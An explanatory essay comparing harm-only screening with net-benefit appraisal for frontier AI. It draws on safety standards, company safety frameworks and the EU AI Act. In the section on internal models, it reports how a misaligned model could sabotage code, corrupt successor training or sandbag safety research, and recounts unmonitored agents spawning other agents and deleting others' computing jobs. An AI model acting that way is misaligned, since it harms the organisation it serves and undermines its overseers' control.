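# Should AI risk assessments weigh benefits against harms, or assess harms alone?

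## What is the difference between assessing harms alone and weighing benefits?

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. It adds safeguards, and then someone has to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. They can check only whether the harms stay under a set limit, or they can also consider what the model would do for medicine, science and everyday work, and judge whether the good outweighs the harm. Regulators of chemicals, medicines, aircraft and power stations have faced the same choice for decades.

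Under harm-only screening, a system passes if its harms stay under a set limit, whatever its benefits. Under net-benefit appraisal, it passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The same model can pass either test and fail the other. People who argue about these tests tend to use "risk", "assessment" and "benefit" in different senses, so these terms need defining first.

### Hazard, harm and risk

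Most of the terms come from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a model's ability to help design a pathogen is a hazard, and the deaths in an epidemic would be the harm. The risk depends on how likely someone is to use the ability and succeed, and on how many people would then die.

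Safeguards can lower the risk without changing the hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the level of risk before safeguards inherent risk and the level after them residual risk. A release decision is about residual risk, since the public gets the model with its safeguards on, or with only those that users can't remove.

AI developers often use a narrower measure, marginal risk, which is the risk one system adds to what already exists or would exist without it. The state of the world they compare against is called the baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include AI models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline rises with every release, total risk can climb while each new model seems to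 add almost no risk.

Residual risk is never zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they discourage loose use of the word "safe" because people take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Deciding whether residual risk is tolerable therefore requires an acceptance criterion, a rule that turns a risk estimate into a yes or a no. Some industries use numerical criteria. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

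AI developers mostly rely on a proxy, a level of capability at which they must add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer's policy refers to reducing risk to an "acceptable" level, but the paper calls for a maximum, ideally in terms of probability and severity.

### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

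A committee of American scientists drew the classic line between risk assessment and risk management in 1983, in the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. The committee was mainly concerned with chemicals that might cause cancer. Assessment has four steps: finding out whether a chemical can cause the disease, estimating how the disease rate rises with the dose, estimating how many people take in how much, and combining the results into an expected number of cases, with the uncertainties stated. In management, an agency compares its possible responses, considers economic, social, political and engineering factors, and picks one. The committee placed value judgments in management, including judgments about which risks are acceptable.

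On these definitions, a risk assessment shouldn't weigh benefits, because weighing them is part of management. But somebody still has to decide about release, and the dispute is over whether that person should count benefits. Sources also draw the boundary between assessment and management in different places. ISO/IEC include in "risk assessment" the step of checking whether a risk exceeds the tolerable level, but the 1983 committee would have left the judgment about what is tolerable to management.

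### The two tests as formulas

Write H for the harm a system does in a year and B for the good it does. Harm-only screening needs two numbers fixed in advance, a size of harm h and a probability p. The system passes if

P(H ≥ h) < p

In words, the chance of a harm of size h or worse has to stay below p. B appears nowhere in the formula.

A single pair of numbers covers only one size of accident, so regulators often use several pairs to draw a curve showing the highest permitted frequency for each number of deaths. The slope of the curve reflects a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, one that kills 100 to 1 in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 to 1 in a billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. If it cut the probability only tenfold,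 every point on the curve would represent the same expected number of deaths. The Dutch rule is therefore stricter about one large accident than about many small ones that kill as many people in total.

Net-benefit appraisal works with averages. The system passes if

E[B] − E[H] > 0

E stands for expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The subtraction makes sense only if B and H have the same unit, usually money, so the appraiser needs a monetary value for deaths. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to a small reduction in many people's risk of dying, not to a particular person's life. If a measure lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average. At $13 million per statistical life, the measure is worth $13 million, or $130 per person. The US Department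 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, and $13.2 million for 2023.

### A fictional model that passes one test and fails the other

In this invented example, an AI model brings $40 billion a year in benefits and does $5 billion a year in ordinary harm, such as fraud and bad advice. It also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people.

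That chance comes to 100 expected deaths a year. At $13 million each, the catastrophe costs $1.3 billion a year in expectation, and the sum in billions is

40 − 5 − 1.3 = 33.7

The model has a net benefit of $33.7 billion a year, so it passes a net-benefit appraisal. A harm-only rule might require the yearly chance of an event killing a million people to stay below 1 in 100,000. The model's risk is ten times that limit, so it fails, and it would still fail if its benefits were $400 billion.

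This ceiling is not especially strict, either. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The fictional rule allows a thousand times as many deaths at ten times the highest of those probabilities.

By contrast, the catastrophe barely changes the net-benefit sum. Its probability would have to be about 27 times as high, roughly 1 in 370 a year, for the total to fall to zero. People disagree about whether an average is a useful guide to a loss so rare and so large.

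A model can also pass a harm-only test and fail net-benefit appraisal. If the same model had no catastrophic risk and only $4 billion in benefits, it would easily pass the ceiling, because a harm-only rule restricts only the harms for which someone has set a limit. It would fail net-benefit appraisal because its $5 billion of harm would exceed its benefits.

The two approaches also treat safeguards differently. Suppose the developer of the original model could use safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe to just under 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would fall from $1.3 billion a year to about $0.13 billion, a gain of about $1.17 billion. Under the harm-only rule, the developer must add the safeguards, whatever they cost, or keep the model off the market. Someone comparing the two versions by net benefit would add them only if they cost less than $1.17 billion a year, including the value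 of any usefulness that customers lose.

### Where benefits can enter

In practice, benefits can still influence a harm-only screening when someone measures the harm, chooses the limit, or makes the final decision. In many disputes, people don't distinguish between these three steps.

The difference depends partly on what counts as harm. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, notes in its 2021 risk lexicon that harm can extend to "the failure to deliver a benefit". A foregone benefit is one that people lose or wait longer for because someone refuses or restricts a system. If foregone benefits count as harm, then keeping the fictional model off the market does $40 billion of harm a year, and harm-only screening becomes net-benefit appraisal. ISO's general standard on risk management has a similar effect, since its definition of risk includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi and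 colleagues prefer the narrower ISO/IEC definition for advanced AI, where the main aim is to protect people.

A measurement of harm can also include benefits in a less obvious way, which the assessor may not intend. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders patch. An assessor who reports the attacks it enables minus the attacks it prevents has already counted a benefit.

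Where the limit is set, say at 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million, usually depends partly on what people get in return for the risk. ISO/IEC list suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine tolerable risk, and OPSS observes that associated benefits usually influence how tolerable a risk is. When the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals in 1983, it looked at the risk society accepted from coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Maritime regulators took a more systematic approach. They used company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation brings society for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work well for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance may never show up in a company's revenue.

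British safety guidance is often read to mean that benefits cannot justify a risk above the limit where risks become unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues take this to be a rule about using a limit, and argue that whoever defines the limit should always take benefits into account. If they are right, a good harm-only rule already includes a judgment about benefits, made once for a whole class of systems, and no company can reopen that judgment for its own product.

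Net-benefit appraisal weighs benefits against harms again in each case, at the final decision. Ziosi and colleagues separate acceptance criteria from criteria for choosing among options such as release, delay, restriction or further safeguards. They discuss cost-benefit analysis as a way to make that choice, but consider it a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. A two-stage test weighs benefits only for systems that have already passed a harm limit, or under a narrow exception. A developer who complains that a fixed harm limit ignores benefits may be right about how the regulator applies the limit, even if the regulator considered benefits when setting it.

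### When "benefits" means harms avoided

In a review of regulation, an economist appraises a rule and considers the technology only through the rule's effects. The harms the rule prevents therefore count as its benefits. Its costs are what people spend on complying, plus the forgone benefits of whatever the rule holds back.

Suppose a government bans the fictional model. The ban's benefits are the harms it prevents, which total $6.3 billion a year: $5 billion in ordinary harm and $1.3 billion in expected deaths. Its costs are the model's $40 billion in lost benefits. The ban's net benefit is therefore minus $33.7 billion, the earlier result with its sign reversed. Anyone who reads that "the benefits are $6.3 billion" has to check whether the writer means the benefits of the model or of the ban.

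American agencies do this kind of calculation under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office issued a new version in 2023. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one.

The first Trump administration screened regulations much as a harm-only assessment screens technologies. It gave agencies a budget for the costs their rules could impose and required them to eliminate two rules for every new one. Neither requirement took account of the rules' benefits, as The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out, and President Biden repealed the order that imposed them on his first day in office. If a budget of that kind counted foregone benefits as costs, it would include the fictional ban's $40 billion a year but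 not the 100 expected deaths the ban prevents.

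## How do AI developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced a rule that considered only harms with one that comes close to asking whether benefits outweigh harms. It explained the change and has published two long reports applying the new rule, so outsiders can follow much of its reasoning from test results to decision. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set limits on harm in their 2025 rulebooks, with some room to consider benefits or what rival companies do.

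### Anthropic's old rule

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The company relied on capability thresholds rather than a numerical definition of "acceptable". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

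Anthropic's staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or treat it as having crossed it. If they then couldn't provide the required protections or an adequate stopgap, the company would replace the model with a weaker one. If the missing protection was against theft, it would delete the stronger model's weights.

Usefulness did not exempt a model from these requirements, but Anthropic still considered benefits in other ways. It wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it drew up the standards, which is when Koessler and colleagues think whoever sets the limits should weigh them. Benefits also affected how it measured harm. Anthropic justified the strict weapons standard partly by saying that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the new danger. It set no threshold for cyberattack skills, and it acknowledged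 that a stricter standard might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills. In a footnote, Anthropic said that it would choose, from the stopgap safeguards that met the safety criteria, the ones that disrupted customers least.

In another footnote, Anthropic made an exception that later became much more important. The company might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small.

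### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's announcement of version 3 (2026) gives several reasons. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so staff could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Some safeguards that future models would need also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

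Anthropic decided not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it would be sure to meet them, because it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Most of these reasons have little to do with benefits. Net-benefit appraisal requires calculating a model's expected harm, which nobody can do if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed a threshold. The argument about competitors does support the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others went ahead with weak protections. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

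Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two standards. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a standard that considers only harms, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. For its own models, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company explicitly says these are not hard commitments.

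Anthropic returns to the harm-only standard in two situations. First, if it has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

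Critics object more to Anthropic abandoning its earlier commitments than to its new test. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on those commitments when making important decisions. If a company can replace a rule as it approaches the limit, the rule protects the public less than its wording suggests. This would also be true of a net-benefit rule.

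### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the first determination under the new policy. Anthropic rated the risk that a Claude model would sabotage the organisation using it as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that a model would help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new types of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty about the latter. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

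On the benefit side, Anthropic counted the good it can do as a leading AI company, beyond what the industry would do anyway. It can steer its models towards especially useful work, such as life sciences and education, develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI with the credibility of a company that builds it. It mostly left out what customers do with Claude, such as writing software, studying diseases and saving time.

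Anthropic gave specific examples of benefits. It offers nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. It had also published methods for testing models and for blocking attempts to bypass their safeguards, and had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. But Anthropic did not estimate how much good any of this does, so nobody can subtract the harms from the benefits.

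Counting only what Anthropic adds is in one way stricter than the calculation for the fictional model, which included all $40 billion of its benefits. If customers would have switched to a competitor's model and got nearly the same help, most of that $40 billion doesn't depend on the release. But this approach also counts Anthropic's own place at the frontier as a public benefit, which gives the company a reason to release every model it makes. Anthropic says there are limits to what it would accept to keep that place, but it doesn't say what they are.

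Anthropic also names a harm it can't measure. Building powerful models may speed up its rivals, who can train on Claude's outputs without permission, learn from leaks or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that the technology sells. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls these effects meaningful caveats to its finding of low risk and doesn't claim to know whether acceleration is good or bad on balance. Staying at the frontier produces both the benefits and the acceleration, so the acceleration, which is the largest unknown in the assessment, could cancel out all the benefits.

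In February this mattered little, because Anthropic thought the risks were low enough for modest benefits to outweigh them. A harm-only rule with a reasonable limit might have led to the same conclusion. Anthropic expected the benefits chapter to matter more if the risks rose.

### The August 2026 report

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), by August Anthropic rated all of its main threats "low", a higher rating than before for every threat except new types of weapon. It had started to act as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. It was also less confident in its rating for automated research, because its best tests no longer detected improvements in the models. Anthropic still concluded that the benefits of current deployment outweighed the identified risks, but acknowledged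 that this could change.

The benefits chapter was longer. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it lists Anthropic's cautious handling of a model called Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for state safety laws, its safeguards, its research on the labour market and its openness about its own failures, among other things. Much of this is good conduct by a company that builds risky technology. Some of it may also be counted twice, because Anthropic's safeguards already reduce residual risk on the harm side. They belong on the benefit side only to the extent that other developers copy or learn from them.

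The reviewer thezvi thinks that several of the claims have merit but that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about the conclusion. Any company that assesses the benefits of its own product has the same problem, and there is evidence from other industries about how large the bias can be.

The harm side got more detailed treatment, though the results were still mostly verbal. Anthropic's own policy page (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". A LessWrong contributor sets out the August method for AI misbehaviour in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic divides the misbehaviour into types, such as known problems and undetected problems that appear in many situations. For each type, the risk is a product:

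risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

This formula is sensible, but Anthropic filled it in with words instead of numbers. For known problems, it rated the chance high, the harm low and the unstopped share low. For undetected widespread problems, it rated the chance "very low" and the unstopped share "somewhat low", and the contributor found no rating for the harm. These words can't be multiplied. "Very low" might mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and when the harm is a global catastrophe, that difference determines whether the risk is acceptable.

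According to thezvi, Anthropic gave numbers for the risk from new biological weapons. For each group that might try to build one, it put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic cites an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times as high at each end, which would fit about ten such groups.

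These figures are enough to begin a net-benefit calculation. The high-end estimate, one chance in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. A 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 would imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, a figure thezvi accepts. Anthropic is considering an event at least ten times as bad, so the expected loss at the high end is also hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Claude would account for only part of that, but if it raised the existing chance by even one hundredth of its value, the added expected loss would still be billions of dollars a year. The benefits chapter has no figure to compare with this. At the low end of the range, the loss would be 400 times smaller. Anthropic again gives its verdict on the weapon risk as a word rather than a number, and thezvi considers even the high-end estimate too low.

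Ratings of residual risk also depend on safeguards being switched on. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but any risk estimate made during those months was wrong if it assumed the filters covered all traffic.

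The policy lacks an acceptance criterion. Three of the four ratings rose between February and August without changing the verdict, and Anthropic hasn't published a level that would change it.

### Who checks the benefit case?

Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing discipline, but they mainly assess risk. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information an outside safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but it hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

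When a review takes place, the reviewers address whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, how sound its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any of its "key claims", and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could treat the report's judgment about whether benefits outweigh harms as a key claim and dispute it, but the policy contains no instruction to do so. Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, so they may know little about measuring a model's benefits to medicine or employment.

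### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides whether a model's risk of severe harm is acceptable without explicitly comparing it with the model's benefits. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches High, the lower of two capability levels, must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the evidence and recommends a decision to the company's leadership, which has the final say.

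As written, this standard considers only harms, but it doesn't quantify "sufficiently". An executive who thinks a model will be very valuable may judge a safeguard sufficient when a colleague would not, and outsiders would see only the conclusion. When a harm limit is unquantified, benefits can influence the decision without anyone having to defend them.

A hard case for the rule arose in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI later gave the model that rating, and in September it released Astra with restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested the model's capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both versions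 broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute tested them with their safeguards switched off. The test therefore provides good evidence of inherent risk but very little evidence of the residual risk that OpenAI had to judge when it released the model.

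OpenAI waited because it couldn't show that the danger was below the limit, and a harm-only rule would require the same. The restricted release is harder to classify. Limiting access can reduce the harm while keeping much of the benefit, particularly with cyber skills, where defenders often have the most to gain. Anthropic had done something similar in April with Mythos Preview. According to *The Deferral Trap* (2026), a University of Maryland publication, the company judged a broad release irresponsible and gave the model to selected technology partners, so that defenders could get ahead before attackers had equivalent tools. A company that can choose its users has less need to decide whether benefits may outweigh an excessive risk, because it can look for a version of the release that stays under the limit.

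Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that protective measures could slow innovation and reduce access, and that developers had to find a balance. The February 2025 version nevertheless bases deployment decisions on harm. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company deploys it only after an internal governance body has approved its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under this rule, benefits affect how demanding the safeguards are, but they don't justify deploying a model whose safety case is inadequate.

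Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives benefits a more prominent place. It says that considering them helps Meta choose safeguards that address significant risks while keeping the model useful. But whether Meta stops, restricts or releases a model depends on risk alone. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists and Meta can't prevent this. If the model would give significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta restricts it to a small research team until the risk falls to moderate. Meta can release a model with moderate risk.

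Because of the word "uniquely," Meta's strictest category depends on what other companies have already released. A model that helps terrorists only as much as a competitor's product does would fall outside it.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Anthropic's 2025 footnote and Meta's word "uniquely" both concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Either test can use marginal risk, since a harm-only rule can set a limit on it and a net-benefit appraisal can subtract it from marginal benefits.

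In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers therefore took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biological tasks, with web browsing, and at hacking challenges. The altered model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High capability level in both areas. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other downloadable models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

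The comparison with o3 concerns an absolute level of danger, regardless of what other downloadable models exist. The result of the comparison with other open models depends on which models are already available, and once gpt-oss was released, it became part of that baseline for the next company's assessment.

As Ziosi and colleagues warned, the total risk can climb. Suppose the limit is the one from the earlier example, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an event that kills a million people, and five developers each release a model that adds a chance of 0.8 in 100,000. Each model passes on its own, but together they create a risk of 4 in 100,000, which is four times the limit, or 40 expected deaths a year. If one developer withdraws, the risk falls only to 3.2 in 100,000.

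The problem is worse if the models are interchangeable. Suppose an attacker needs only one of them, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 4 in 100,000 whether one model is available or five. Each developer can then correctly report that its marginal risk is zero, even though the total risk is four times the limit. Four of the five companies could leave the market without lowering that risk.

The best argument for marginal reasoning is that when competitors offer interchangeable models, a cautious developer that withdraws gives up its revenue, its safety research and its influence on policy without protecting the public. The danger may increase if its customers move to a company with weaker safeguards. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is based on this argument.

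When five companies have similar models, each can correctly argue that releasing its own adds little risk because the other four are available, yet everyone would be safer if all five held back. The argument therefore can't serve as a rule for the whole industry unless someone outside it tracks the total risk. It has also become a standard reservation in companies' safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote into their 2025 rules that they might lower their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

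The argument also treats competitors' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But its February report lists several ways its models speed up those systems' development, and thezvi thinks that Anthropic's lead is driving OpenAI in particular to push harder. If that is right, Anthropic causes some of the baseline risk, and a marginal analysis that leaves this out understates the risk the company adds.

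OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit how they use the marginal argument. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released such a model, finds that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it, and remains more protective than the competitor. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal analysis to go ahead, it must describe how its rivals' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own, explain how this affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These conditions make use of the argument visible and somewhat awkward, but they don't limit the total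 risk.

With a fixed baseline, a competitor's recent release doesn't make a new model look safer. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker compared with the tools available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, all five interchangeable models would score 4 in 100,000 and fail. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also considers how large the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own, which has much the same effect.

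A fixed baseline also blocks the sixth interchangeable model, which would add no danger and might do some good. This drawback is worth accepting only if one company's restraint can influence other companies or governments. Otherwise, a fixed baseline gives up benefits and achieves nothing. But if several companies can sustain restraint, a fixed baseline is the only version of the test that gives any of them a reason to start.

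### When a company keeps a model to itself

A developer that withholds a model gives up some benefits, but it avoids the risks only if it doesn't use the model internally either. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios reported that the company was using it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out on its own. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest model available outside the company. Nothing published shows that Anthropic withheld Model 2 because it was dangerous, and it may just be a specialised tool for internal work.

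Internal use removes some risks, since strangers can't ask the model for help with a weapon and competitors can't train on its answers. Other risks remain or grow. Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe in several ways from inside an AI company, where it could hide flaws in code, corrupt the training of its successors or withhold effort on safety research. The August report considers outside use less dangerous for this kind of harm, because there is less of it and customers are more cautious. It also describes an internal incident in which an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent launched others, also unmonitored, and they deleted other people's computing jobs before anyone shut them down. The damage was minor and apparently accidental. Someone could also steal an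 unreleased model, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's protections don't aim to stop state hackers.

A rule that covers only release can miss the risks of a model kept inside the company, as the fictional model shows. It had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, ten times the limit, so its developer couldn't sell it. Suppose half of that chance came from misuse by the public and half from sabotage or theft at the company. If the developer keeps the model for its own research, the public loses the $40 billion in benefits, and a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a million deaths remains, which is still five times the limit.

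In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

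Keeping models internal also changes who benefits. The company's own research speeds up, while outside scientists, defenders and competitors with better safeguards get nothing. In August, a person quoted by Axios argued that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause its internal work, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). For the public, keeping models internal could be worse than either releasing them or halting work, because the risk and the concentration of power remain without the wider benefits.

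The written rules cover internal models unevenly. OpenAI's requirement for Critical models applies during development, whether or not the model is released. Under version 3.4 of its policy, if Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a risk analysis within 30 days. The analysis may appear after the model has been in use for some time.

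## What do AI laws and official guidelines require?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it has to follow the law. EU law on AI focuses mainly on harm and rarely lets a product's benefits excuse its risks. American privacy and consumer law weighs benefits against risks. California and New York, which regulate the most powerful models directly, let developers choose their own test but require them to publish and follow it.

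### Bans in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits some uses of AI outright. Companies may not build facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, for example, and employers may not use AI to infer their employees' emotions. A company can't get permission by showing that its product does more good than harm.

Some benefits count because lawmakers wrote them in as exceptions. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in serious crimes. The police rule is a two-stage test. After establishing that a use has one of these purposes, police must consider how it would affect people's rights and how much harm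 would result if they didn't use the system, which is a foregone benefit.

In July 2026 EU lawmakers added two bans, on AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company may not sell a system made for either purpose, or a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, companies had to stop these practices by 2 December 2026. A company can defend an image generator by showing that it has good safeguards, but not by showing that it is useful to designers. The word "reasonable" may leave a court some room to consider what better safeguards would have cost.

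### "Judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 is the main rule on risk for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not define "acceptable", and the provider is usually the first to make that judgment.

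Article 9 has no clause that lets benefits offset a risk. It also requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", with no mention of cost. Read literally, this is much stricter than net-benefit appraisal, which requires only safeguards that are worth their cost.

The EU's medical device law and its AI Act have very similar sentences about residual risk, but only the medical device law also requires that risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. This suggests that EU lawmakers, who had a model for including benefits, chose not to use it.

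While the Act was still a bill, the legal paper *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called its approach unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The bill required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The final Act covers only "relevant" residual risk, but it has no cost-benefit clause.

Another proposal, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, is to interpret "acceptable" using established principles such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). This British safety principle requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit of doing so. If courts took this view, they would consider the burden of a safeguard, including any usefulness the product lost. The product's total benefits still wouldn't excuse a risk that the company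 could reduce with little burden.

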